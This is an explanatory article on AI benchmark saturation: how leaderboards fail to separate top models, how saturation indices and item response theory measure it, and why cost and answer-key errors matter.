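# Benchmark saturation and the reporting of cost and compute alongside accuracy

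## Benchmarks, leaderboards and the cost of a score

Researchers compare artificial intelligence (AI) models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Models have improved so quickly that many benchmarks are now saturated, meaning their scores no longer distinguish the best models. Producing a score also costs money for computation, energy and staff time, but developers have usually published scores without these costs. The researchers who first asked for both had reasons largely unrelated to saturation. A newer question is whether cost figures also help when accuracy no longer separates models.

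The individual questions or tasks in a benchmark are called items. Each item pairs an input, such as a passage of text and a question about it, with an answer that the benchmark's makers have recorded as correct. The most common scoring rule is accuracy, the share of items that a model gets right, so a model with 900 correct answers on a test of 1,000 items has an accuracy of 90%. Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what score guessing would produce. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) puts the floor at 50% for a test with two equally common answers, because a random guesser would score that much. An accuracy of 60% is therefore poor on a yes/no test but respectable on a test with ten options per question.

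A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their benchmark scores. In *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) use the word for any ranking by performance on a shared benchmark, and assume that every model is tested on the same held-out data, which developers did not use in training. Leaderboards influence what researchers work on because a new record brings recognition. Ott and colleagues, who gathered results for 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision, therefore hold that benchmarks steer progress in AI as well as measure it.

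Most models on today's leaderboards are foundation models. A developer trains such a model once, on a very large and general body of data, and other people then use it for many purposes. A language model trains mostly on text and learns by predicting words hidden from it, so nobody has to label the text by hand. Training sets the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Leading language models had a few hundred million parameters in 2018 and more than ten billion by the end of 2019.

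Training sets a model's parameters. It often has two stages, a long one on general text and a short one, called fine-tuning, on examples of a particular task. Inference means using the finished model to get answers, which leaves the parameters unchanged. Both consist of enormous numbers of simple arithmetic steps. Compute is the amount of this arithmetic, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. A developer pays for a training run once, but inference costs money for every question. That cost grows with the length of the text the model reads and writes, which developers count in tokens (words or pieces of words).

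### GLUE and SuperGLUE

Two language tests from the late 2010s show how quickly a benchmark can go from hard to nearly saturated. In April 2018 a group from New York University, the University of Washington and the AI company DeepMind released the General Language Understanding Evaluation, or GLUE, which combines nine existing sets of English sentences and sentence pairs (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018). In one task the model decides whether a sentence is grammatical, and in another whether a line from a film review is positive. In others it decides whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing, or whether one sentence follows from another.

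Models took longest to do well on WNLI, which requires working out what a pronoun refers to. In an example from Microsoft, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and the reader has to work out who "they" are. If the verb changes from "feared" to "advocated", the answer changes from the councilmen to the demonstrators. People do this using ordinary knowledge of the world, and the test's designers wrote the items so that simple statistical tricks would fail.

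To enter the GLUE leaderboard, a team ran its system on the test items and uploaded the answers to a website that kept many of the correct labels private. The site returned a score for each of the nine tasks and their unweighted average, which determined the system's rank. Each task therefore supplied one ninth of the final score, even though WNLI had 146 test items and the Quora task had about 391,000.

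GLUE appeared just as foundation models did. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) report in *SuperGLUE* that GLUE scores rose from 63.7 for the best baseline without the new style of pretraining to 72.8 for OpenAI's first GPT model and 80.2 for Google's BERT. They attribute the gains to larger models, more compute and more data, along with new designs. Scores and resource use therefore rose together from early on, although the leaderboard's headline number did not reflect the resources used.

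In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured how well people did on the same test to find out how much room models had left to improve. Crowdworkers read brief instructions for each task and practised on 20 examples. Five workers then labelled each item in a random sample of at most 500 per task, and the majority answer counted as the human one. People averaged 87.1, compared with 83.9 for the best model as of May 24, 2019.

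The human lead lasted less than two more weeks. On June 6, 2019, Microsoft's model MT-DNN scored 87.6, according to the company. Most of the gain came from WNLI. Earlier systems had scored 65.1 on that task, the score a program gets by always giving the more common answer, and a new method raised MT-DNN's score to 89.0. On 146 items, that is 35 more correct answers. Because the tasks are weighted equally, those 35 answers added about 2.7 points to the overall average, five times the margin by which the model beat the human baseline. People still did better on WNLI, with a score of 95.9.

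The GLUE team had already released a successor, SuperGLUE, in May 2019. It had eight tasks, two of the hardest from GLUE and six from a public call for proposals. Wang and colleagues wanted tasks that most college-educated English speakers could solve but current systems could not. One task tests reasoning about cause and effect. In one example, a person's body cast a shadow over the grass, and the model must choose the more likely cause: the sun was rising, or somebody had cut the grass. The human baseline for SuperGLUE as a whole was 89.8. The strongest baseline model, a version of BERT with extra training on related data, reached 71.5, and the team expected the gap to be hard to close.

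Models closed the gap with the human baseline in about twenty months. A conference presentation of *DeBERTa*, a Microsoft language model, shows leaderboard scores rising from 69 for plain BERT to 84.6 for Facebook's RoBERTa and then 89.3 for Google's T5. VentureBeat reported that by early January 2021, DeBERTa and a Google system called T5 + Meena had both passed the human baseline. Microsoft gave DeBERTa's score as 89.9 for a single model and 90.3 for an ensemble, which combines the answers of several models.

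None of this showed that machines understood language as well as people do, and Microsoft itself wrote that DeBERTa was "by no means" at that level. The human baselines were also weaker than the word "human" suggests. Nangia and Bowman called theirs conservative, and on the grammar task it was 4.9 points below a figure that other researchers had obtained from doctoral students in linguistics. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) found that people and models had mostly not taken the same test on SuperGLUE. The models answered every item, while the people answered a sample, which for one reading task covered 3% of the test set. Workers on another task earned $3.60 an hour, which gave them little incentive to read closely. By the time of that critique, people ranked 23rd on the GLUE leaderboard and 8th on SuperGLUE's. The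 milestones of June 2019 and January 2021 were real but modest, because the models had overtaken briefly trained crowdworkers on these particular items.

Later tests have followed the same pattern. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, the top fifteen models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, were separated by just over four percentage points in early 2026. In late 2026, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis listed MMLU-Pro under "Legacy Evaluations" on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, along with the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond and the deliberately difficult Humanity's Last Exam.

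### Where a score uses resources

Producing a benchmark score uses resources at three stages. Developers first experiment with different designs and settings, discarding most of the results. They then train the final model. Finally, the model answers the test questions, a step called inference that must be run again whenever someone repeats the test. A published accuracy figure does not show the resources used at any of these stages.

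*SMART* (2019), a paper on fine-tuning, reproduces the GLUE leaderboard as of December 5, 2019. A version of MT-DNN with 356 million parameters scored 89.9, and T5, with 11 billion, scored 89.7. The T5 paper, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), reports that scaling the model up to that size was the most important ingredient in its best results, but another team reached nearly the same score with about a thirtieth of the parameters.

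The smaller entry may have used more than a thirtieth of the larger one's compute, because its score mixed results from a single model with results from an ensemble, and an ensemble multiplies the computation needed for inference. The same leaderboard includes ALBERT, which has 235 million parameters. *SMART* notes that it needs about as much computation as a BERT with 3 billion, because it uses the same parameters repeatedly. Parameter count therefore gives only a hint of how much compute a model uses, and finding the actual amount requires measuring it.

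Suppose that models A and B each answer 900 of 1,000 items correctly. Model A uses 400 tokens per item, at a price of $2 per million tokens. Model B reasons at length before it answers and uses 10,000 tokens per item, at $4 per million. One item costs 0.08 cents with A and 4 cents with B, so the whole test costs 80 cents with A and $40 with B. Both appear on the leaderboard at 90%, although B costs fifty times as much to run. A research group could easily afford either test, but a company with a million similar questions a day would pay $800 a day for A and $40,000 a day for B.

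The ratio of fifty covers inference only. Suppose A's developer spent $10 million on training and B's developer spent $2 million, perhaps because A needed much longer training to answer well in so few words. Counting both training and inference, B is cheaper until each model has answered about 204 million questions, after which A is cheaper. Which model is more efficient depends on which costs one counts and how much the model will be used.

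Most leaderboards leave such differences out of the ranking; Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe leaderboards as treating the cost of a prediction as zero. When the gaps in accuracy were wide, the ranking at least showed which model was better at the task. Models A and B are tied, so the ranking doesn't help a reader choose between them.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) treats saturation as neutral in itself, since scores may level off because the best models have mastered the task. But the models may also still differ in ways that the test is too coarse to detect. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) gives evidence of this for AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step work such as programming. Hu re-scored runs from eight benchmarks and traced much of the apparent saturation to scoring each run only as a pass or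 a fail. In one repeated test, models that tied on that measure differed more than tenfold on a quantity that pass/fail scoring discards.

The other question is whether cost figures can show differences in ability that accuracy scores no longer show. Stanford HAI observes that competition among developers is shifting toward cost and reliability as their models become hard to tell apart, so buyers evidently want cost information. They could use it to choose a model and still learn little about its ability. Hu proposes finer grading to restore the ranking and keeps cost on a separate axis, which suggests that the price of an answer is separate from the quality of the work behind it. If so, a fifty-fold difference in cost between two models that both score 90% is enough to decide which one to buy but doesn't show which would do better on a harder test.

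## What it means for a benchmark to be saturated

A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models and are close to the highest that the benchmark allows. Akhtar and colleagues found no agreed way to decide when a benchmark is saturated, so they split the definition into two conditions. The gaps between the top models' scores must be no larger than chance could produce, and the best score must be approaching the ceiling, the highest score a model can reach in practice. The ceiling is often below 100% because some of the recorded answers are wrong, and a model loses marks on those items when it answers correctly.

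A benchmark is stagnant when the top models score alike but well below the ceiling. A stagnant benchmark could still separate better models, whereas a saturated one leaves them almost no room to score higher. Both terms are relative to the best models at a particular date. A test that cannot separate today's five best models may still rank small, cheap models well.

Other researchers define saturation differently. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares 41 models on recognising what a user wants from a short request, and counts a test as saturated when more than half of the models exceed 80% accuracy. On SNIPS, a smart-home test with only seven possible answers, 32 models exceeded 80%, including BLOOM-7B, which scored 91.4% despite doing very badly elsewhere. This rule identifies easy tests well, but a test could meet it while the scores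 of the top five models still ranged from 85% to 99%.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) measures saturation by how consistently a single model's score moves in one direction during training. It calculates this as the rank correlation between the order of the model's saved copies and their scores. A developer monitoring a training run needs this information, but it doesn't show whether the benchmark can distinguish between finished models made by different companies.

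### Plateaus below the ceiling

Suppose the five best models all score about 40% on a test of 1,000 items. Their scores are too close to rank them, but each model fails about 600 items, so the benchmark looks stagnant. A new training method might lift one model to 60%, and the test could then rank models again. Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example of a test that stagnated before progress resumed.

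Whether 40% is stagnation depends on the highest possible score, which is usually unknown. If many of the questions had no single right answer, 40% might be close to that maximum, and the test would be saturated. Majumdar (2026) argues in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that some tasks do have low ceilings. The argument rests on the ratio I(X;Y)/H(Y), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output Y before anyone has seen the prompt X, and I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the prompt removes. The ratio is 1 for an arithmetic problem, because the question determines the answer, but it is lower for a short story, because readers want different things and no prompt can remove that disagreement.

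Majumdar looked for such ceilings by comparing benchmarks in coding, mathematics, question answering and writing. On every mathematics test where the top scores were close together, the best score was near perfect. The top scores on nearly all the writing tests were also close together, but mostly well below the maximum. Majumdar takes this as a sign that part of the task cannot be precisely defined, but the evidence is equally consistent with stagnation. A later model that scored much higher would rule out the low ceiling, but years without such a model would not prove that the ceiling exists.

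In their 2022 mapping of 3,765 benchmarks, Ott and colleagues traced how the record score on each benchmark changed over time, keeping only histories with at least five records spread over at least a year. That left 1,079 histories from 654 benchmarks, some of which use several scoring measures. A clustering program sorted the histories by shape. In 460 the record rose fairly steadily, in 241 it stayed flat and then jumped, and in 378 it rose early and then levelled off.

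Ott and colleagues called that last group "saturation/stagnation" because a curve can flatten when the benchmark reaches its ceiling, when the technology stops improving, or when researchers lose interest and stop submitting results. They took their results from the website Papers With Code and estimated from a sample that it held only about a third of published record scores, so some of the flat curves may have kept rising in papers the website missed. The mapping established that plateaus were common across language and vision research well before today's models, but not how many occurred because a benchmark had reached its ceiling.

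### Human-level scores, solved tasks and contamination

A benchmark can still show differences between models after one of them matches the human score, though people often treat it as finished at that point. On GLUE, for example, the top scores kept rising after a model had passed the human average. Akhtar and colleagues leave human baselines out of their definition of saturation for this reason, and also because many benchmarks have no reliable baseline.

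Scores do plateau at human performance when the scoring rule gives no credit for exceeding it. ALE-Bench gives each AI agent a contest score, and Hu found that these scores separate the top ten agents. When Hu instead graded each run by whether it beat the median human contestant, the ten agents tied, although nearly half of the runs had beaten that contestant. The tasks and runs were the same in both cases, so the tie came from the grading rule.

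Models can also saturate a benchmark without mastering the task it is meant to represent. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, gives models problems from real software projects and passes a code change if it satisfies a set of automated tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of such projects whether they would accept passing changes written by agents dating from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. A perfect score would therefore not show that a model could do a maintainer's job unaided. However, the result may understate the models' ability, because METR did not give the agents the comments and chance to revise that a human programmer normally gets.

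Contamination means that test items or their answers were in a model's training data. It can raise scores to the ceiling without a matching gain in ability, so models may appear to have mastered the benchmark. But a benchmark can be contaminated while its top score is still well below 100%. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described the benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommended a replacement, although the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, according to OpenAI.

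Faulty tests account for much of the gap between the leading score of 80.9% and 100%. OpenAI audited the tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that could reject correct code. A model that wrote correct code for every task but had never seen the expected solutions might therefore score only about 84%, roughly 3 points above the leading score. A model that had memorised the solutions could score higher, because it might reproduce details that the faulty tests check for but the instructions omit.

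The recommended replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, shows how rough such estimates of the ceiling are. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* puts the share of broken tasks at about 30%, which would suggest a ceiling near 70%. But the best score had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even a model that passes every sound task must also pass about a third of the tasks OpenAI considers broken to score that high. Some faults evidently leave a task passable, so subtracting the share of broken tasks from 100% is not enough to find the ceiling.

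### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turned their definition into a number between 0 and 1 that anyone can calculate from a leaderboard. The calculation compares the gap in scores between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance alone might produce.

The calculation starts from the standard error of each score, which is the typical size of the chance variation from testing on a limited number of items. For a score s, written as a fraction, on n independent items, the standard error is usually calculated as √(s(1 − s)/n). Akhtar and colleagues replace n with its square root so that the size of the test affects the result less. A test of 10,000 items therefore counts as if it had 100.

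The two standard errors are then combined into one for the gap between the models:

SE of the gap = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/n^0.5 + s₅(1 − s₅)/n^0.5)

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives R:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE of the gap

The index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores, measured in standard errors. The index is 1 when the two scores are equal, 0.37 when the gap is one standard error, and 0.02 when it is two. Akhtar and colleagues describe saturation as very high when the index is 0.9 or more, high from 0.7 to 0.9, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, low from 0.01 to 0.3, and very low below 0.01.

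If the best model scores 95% on a test of 10,000 items and the fifth-best scores 93%, the products s(1 − s) are 0.0475 and 0.0651, which add up to 0.1126. Dividing this sum by 100, the square root of 10,000, and then taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points. Dividing the 2-point gap between the models by the standard error gives an R of about 0.60. The index is then about 0.70, just high enough for the benchmark to qualify as highly saturated.

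With the full 10,000 items in the formula, the standard error is ten times smaller, at 0.34 points. R rises to about 6, and the index falls to less than one in a trillion. On this calculation the two models clearly differ, since the better one answered 200 more questions correctly. The exponent applied to n therefore determines whether the same leaderboard counts as highly saturated or not saturated at all.

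### Results for 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues studied which benchmarks saturate, starting with 190 mentioned in 61 technical reports and similar documents that major AI developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. The team kept text-only benchmarks with clear scoring rules and usable leaderboards, and required those from the developers' documents to appear in at least five of them. It then added some benchmarks to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English, for a total of 60. A group of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each, such as its age, its number of items, who wrote the questions and whether the answers were public.

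The index was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, or nearly half, and at least 0.9 for 14 of those. The selection favoured tests that developers like to report, so these proportions describe well-known benchmarks better than benchmarks in general.

Hiding the test data made no detectable difference to saturation in the study by Akhtar and colleagues. Many benchmark designers keep answers private so that models cannot train on them, and the researchers had expected private tests to last longer. But fewer than ten of the 60 benchmarks were private, so a single benchmark crossing the threshold changes the private saturation rate by more than ten percentage points, and even a substantial benefit could have gone unnoticed. Their conference slides therefore go too far in listing the protective effect of private test sets among the myths that the study disproves.

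Answer format made no clear difference either. Tests with free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests, and here the groups were similar in size (31 and 28). English-only tests were more often saturated than multilingual ones, but they were 16 months older on average, and Akhtar and colleagues attribute the difference in saturation to age.

Age was only weakly related to saturation. Among benchmarks released in the past two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index rose with age, from 0.51 to 0.60. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, although age was among the most consistent predictors in a regression that included many properties. The study compared old and new benchmarks using one snapshot of each leaderboard, rather than following benchmarks over time, and the two groups may have differed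 in difficulty from the start.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues cite ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, as expert-designed tests that still distinguished between models after years of use. Expert authorship plausibly helps, since experts can write questions that crowdworkers could not answer. But the crowdsourced tests were older on the whole, and the study could not fully separate the effect of age from that of authorship.

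Benchmarks with more items were also less saturated. That result is partly built into the index, because a larger n always reduces the standard error, even with the square root. If the models scoring 95% and 93% had taken a test of 400 items instead of 10,000, the index would have been 0.93 instead of 0.70. The advice to add items is sound, since larger tests can detect smaller differences, but it follows from the formula without any data.

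### Where the index goes wrong

The index does not test half of the definition of saturation, that the best score is near the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues treat the best observed score as the ceiling, so every benchmark meets this condition. They acknowledge that a high index may therefore mean stagnation. LiveBench, a regularly updated test of general ability, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. The 29 benchmarks with high index values have leading models that score alike, but an unknown number of these benchmarks may be stagnant.

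The formula rates stagnant tests as slightly more saturated than tests with scores near the ceiling. Chance variation is greatest for scores near 50% and smallest near 0% or 100%, so the same gap counts for less in the middle of the scale. On a test of 1,000 items, scores of 40% and 39% give an index of 0.99, even though there are 60 points left to gain, while scores of 99% and 98% give 0.90.

*Benchmark Health Index* (2026) avoids this confusion by measuring the spread of scores and the remaining headroom separately. It also measures how widely researchers use the benchmark. It combines all three measures into a final score, but readers can check them individually to see whether a benchmark lacks headroom or only spread. Someone still has to decide how much of the headroom is reachable, a problem SWE-Bench Pro illustrates.

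The labels also conflict with the study's own statistical test. Akhtar and colleagues treat two scores as indistinguishable when the gap between them is less than 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for 95% confidence. A gap of 1.5 standard errors is below that threshold, yet it gives an index of about 0.11, which they label low saturation. The gap has to be smaller than about 0.6 standard errors for a benchmark to reach the "high" category. When the gap is between about 0.6 and 1.96 standard errors, the test can't distinguish the top models, but the benchmark is still labeled as having moderate or low saturation.

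Two of the study's examples fall into that range. On Humanity's Last Exam, a deliberately difficult test of expert knowledge, the gap between the first and fifth models is 1.23 standard errors. Akhtar and colleagues credit the benchmark with strong discriminating power, but by their threshold of 1.96 the two models are indistinguishable. They write that the gap on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, exceeds the uncertainty, but their figures show a gap of 6.7 points and a standard error of 8.6.

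The choice of n^0.5 has the largest effect. Using n instead raises the original index to the power √n, so the result is high only if the original was extremely close to 1. On a test of 500 items, the original index must be above 0.98 for the benchmark to still count as highly saturated. The table applies the full n to the five examples that Akhtar and colleagues describe in detail. MATH-500 is a set of competition mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

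| Benchmark | Items | Gap (points) | Index with n^0.5 | Index with full n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | below 0.001 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 (moderate) | practically 0 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | practically 0 (very low) |

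All five labels change. MATH-500 drops from very high to low saturation, even though its best model, at 99.2%, answered only five more problems correctly than the fifth-best. Akhtar and colleagues found that only 18.3% of all 60 benchmarks keep their label when the full n replaces its square root.

The square root is partly justified because the standard formula covers only the chance variation from having a limited number of items, and leaderboard scores contain other errors. Different leaderboards for the same benchmark may use different prompts or grading methods. The tests can also be wrong. Hu found that neighbouring agents in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the errors in its tests. Using the full n would treat such scores as far more precise than they are. But these errors do not grow with the size of the test in the way that n^0.5 implies, so the square root is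 a rough allowance for them rather than an estimate.

The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is much more stable than the labels. The five in the table stay in the same order under both formulas, and Akhtar and colleagues report a stable ranking for the full set. The index is therefore reasonable evidence that MATH-500 separates its leading models less well than TruthfulQA does, but poor evidence that the number of benchmarks that have stopped separating theirs is 29 rather than 10 or 40.

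## Why scores near the top stop separating models

A question that every leading model answers correctly adds the same point to each model's score, so it doesn't help rank them. As models improve, this becomes true of more of a benchmark's questions, and the ranking comes to depend on the few that some leading models still fail. Many of those questions have mistakes in the answer key.

### How much one item reveals

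Educational testers have long had a theory of how much each question contributes to a measurement, called item response theory. Its simplest formula, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, gives the chance p that a test-taker answers an item correctly:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. One extra unit of ability raises it to 73%, a second to 88% and a third to 95%.

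An item measures ability well if a small change in ability shifts the chance of a right answer, p, by a lot relative to the randomness of the answer. Under this formula, p rises at a rate of p(1 − p) per unit of ability, and the variance of an answer is also p(1 − p). An item's information is the square of that rate divided by the variance, which also equals p(1 − p). The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the items' total information.

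An item's information is therefore 0.25 when the model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and about 0.02 when the chance is 98%. A test made up of the easier items needs about 13 times as many items to measure the model's ability with the same precision. The table assumes that all items on a test are equally difficult. Its last two columns show, for a test of 1,000 items, how many points a model gains from 0.2 units of extra ability and the standard error of its score.

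| Chance of a right answer | Information per item | Items needed to match 100 items at 50% | Gain in score (points) | Standard error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 156 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 278 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 95% | 0.048 | 526 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 98% | 0.020 | 1,276 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The last column shows that the standard error shrinks as scores approach 100%, but the gain from a given improvement in ability shrinks much faster. At 50%, that improvement raises the score by about three standard errors, which is easy to detect, but at 98% it raises the score by less than one.

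Real benchmarks mix easy and hard items. If a model has a 99% chance of answering each of 900 items correctly and a 50% chance on each of another 100, it will score about 94%. The 100 hard items provide about three quarters of the information about the model's ability.

In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) fitted Rasch's formula to 25 benchmarks to estimate the difficulty of each item, because an item's failure rate depends on how capable the tested models are. They argue that a benchmark can mislead if its mix of difficulties differs from the one that matters to its users. Two models that differ mainly on hard questions will look nearly tied on a benchmark made up mostly of easy ones. A benchmark can also have gaps in difficulty. If it has easy items and very hard ones but none in between, a model can improve a great deal on questions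 of intermediate difficulty without raising its score. They prove that no number of repeated runs can reliably detect an improvement within such a gap. A saturated benchmark is an extreme case, since it has almost no sound items beyond the reach of the best models.

The factor of 13 holds only when items are equally good at telling stronger models from weaker ones. A common extension multiplies θ − b by the item's discrimination, a, and the information becomes a²p(1 − p). *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that discrimination varied about tenfold within each of eight benchmarks. An item with a discrimination of 3.6 is as informative at 98% as an item with a discrimination of 1 is at 50%. A few items with high discrimination can therefore keep a benchmark useful for longer than the table suggests.

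Both formulas also assume that a more able model has a better chance of answering each item correctly. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) relaxes this assumption by placing models and items in a shared space, where the distance between a model and an item affects that chance. Two models with the same overall ability can then have different strengths, which a single number does not capture.

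### Tests that adapt to the model

If most of the information comes from items near a model's level, a test can save effort by using mainly those items. Computerised exams for people already do this, following a right answer with a harder question and a wrong answer with an easier one. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* applied the method to language models.

The team first estimated the difficulty and discrimination of every item in six benchmarks, using published results from 102 models. It then tested six other models at 61 to 94 points during training. After each answer, a program updated its estimate of the model's ability and chose the unused item that would be most informative at that ability level. For comparison, the team drew items at random and scored the answers either by accuracy or by estimated ability.

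To test whether the results generalized beyond the benchmark, the team used them to predict how the models would rank on a different benchmark of the same skill. It also measured how much a model's result varied from one point in training to the next. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Method | Error in predicted rank, 50 items | Variation during training, 50 items | Error in predicted rank, 500 items | Variation during training, 500 items |
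| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random items, accuracy | 15.2 | 19.1 | 9.1 | 10.2 |
| Random items, estimated ability | 11.1 | 15.7 | 8.4 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive items, estimated ability | 8.8 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 4.9 |

Results from fifty adaptively chosen items varied less than results from 500 random items scored by accuracy, but predicted models' rank only slightly better. Most of the improvement in predicted rank came from scoring models by estimated ability, and most of the reduction in variation came from choosing items adaptively. Earlier methods that used item response theory without adapting the test sometimes made results noisier, which led other researchers to call the theory a false promise for language models.

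Adaptive testing also delayed a plateau. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, one model's accuracy on 500 random items hardly rose during the last 30% of training, while its estimated ability on 500 adaptively chosen items kept rising. Part of the plateau therefore came from choosing items at random and scoring by accuracy.

These models had between 2.8 and 65 billion parameters and were only partly trained, so many benchmark items were still hard for them. The leading models may have no hard items left, and adaptive testing cannot add any, because it only makes better use of the informative items already in a benchmark. The method also assigns the same maximum difficulty to every item that all 102 original models failed, so it cannot distinguish among the hardest items when a stronger model is tested.

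Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, give further evidence that choosing the right items matters more than having many. They define a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of similar-sized models, and its noise as the variation in a model's score over the last few steps of training, both relative to the average score. The signal-to-noise ratio correlated at 0.79 with how often small models ranked training datasets in the same order as larger models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, the 16 subjects with the highest ratios together had a higher ratio than the whole test, and small models' rankings based on them matched those of larger models 2.6 percentage points more often.

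An item that a model has a 2% chance of solving is as uninformative as one it has a 98% chance of solving, because p(1 − p) is symmetric. Small models fail most competition mathematics problems, and Heineman and colleagues found a signal-to-noise ratio of only 1.9 when they graded such problems as right or wrong. The ratio rose to almost 90 when they instead measured the probability a model gave to the correct answer. This suggests that finer grading could also help near the ceiling, but their signal covers the whole group of models, so a high ratio does not guarantee that a benchmark separates the best two.

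### Comparing two models on the same items

The saturation index treats two models' scores as if they came from separate tests. But both models answer the same questions, and comparing their results question by question can detect smaller differences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this method because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, so it increases precision without requiring more data.

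Suppose model A scores 95% and model B scores 94% on the same 1,000 items. If the two scores are treated as independent, the gap between them has a standard error of about 1 point. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives a z of about 1, well below the 1.96 that researchers usually require to call a difference statistically significant.

In a paired comparison, items that both models answer correctly or both fail drop out. What remains is A's wins, which A answers correctly and B does not, and A's losses, which are the reverse. If the models were equally good, each of these items would be like a coin toss, so:

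z ≈ (wins − losses) / √(wins + losses)

If model A scores 95% and model B scores 94% on the same 1,000 items, A has 10 more wins (items only A answers correctly) than losses (items only B answers correctly). With 30 wins and 20 losses, z is 10/√50, or about 1.4, and the gap is not significant. With 12 wins and 2 losses, z is 10/√14, or about 2.7, and the gap is significant. Readers can't distinguish these cases on a leaderboard that publishes only total scores.

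With so few disagreements, an exact calculation is safer than the approximation. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which presents a Yiddish language model, uses the coin-toss probabilities directly. By that method, two equally good models would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 20 about 20% of the time, and at least as unevenly as 12 to 2 about 1.3% of the time. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) keeps the approximation but subtracts 1 from the difference between wins and losses before dividing. That lowers the two z values to 1.3 and 2.4 but doesn't change the conclusions.

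Real pairs of models usually resemble the 30–20 case. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs and found that the paired standard error is usually close to that of a single model's score, √(p(1 − p)/n). For two models near 95% on 1,000 items, this implies about 50 disagreements. For there to be only 14 disagreements, the models would have to fail almost exactly the same questions, as two versions of one model might. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, Wang's rule gives a standard error of 1.8 points for models scoring about 80%, so a lead has to be about 3.5 points to be significant.

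Much of the remaining noise comes from models answering the same question differently on different attempts, and averaging over repeated attempts reduces it. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, Wang estimates that for models scoring around 50%, a lead must be 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison and 8 in a paired one. With both pairing and averaging, 2 to 4 points are enough. However, each repetition takes as much compute as the original test, and repetition doesn't remove the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

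Some tests provide less information than their number of questions suggests. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may fail them all. When Miller accounted for this grouping on the DROP reading test, the standard error tripled.

A benchmark can also fail to separate its leaders when scores are low. *DRBENCHER* (2026) tests agents that look up facts and calculate with them, and reports paired comparisons on 268 questions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1%, clearly ahead of GPT-5.2 at 10.6%. But Gemini Flash scored 18.4%, and if it and Opus were equally good, a lead at least as large as Opus's would still appear about 24% of the time.

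### Errors in the answer key

Statistical tests assume that the answer key is correct. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects for errors. They found errors in more than 9% of the sample and estimated a rate of 6.49% for the full benchmark. Some questions had the wrong answer in the key, and others had several right answers or none. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it does not include.

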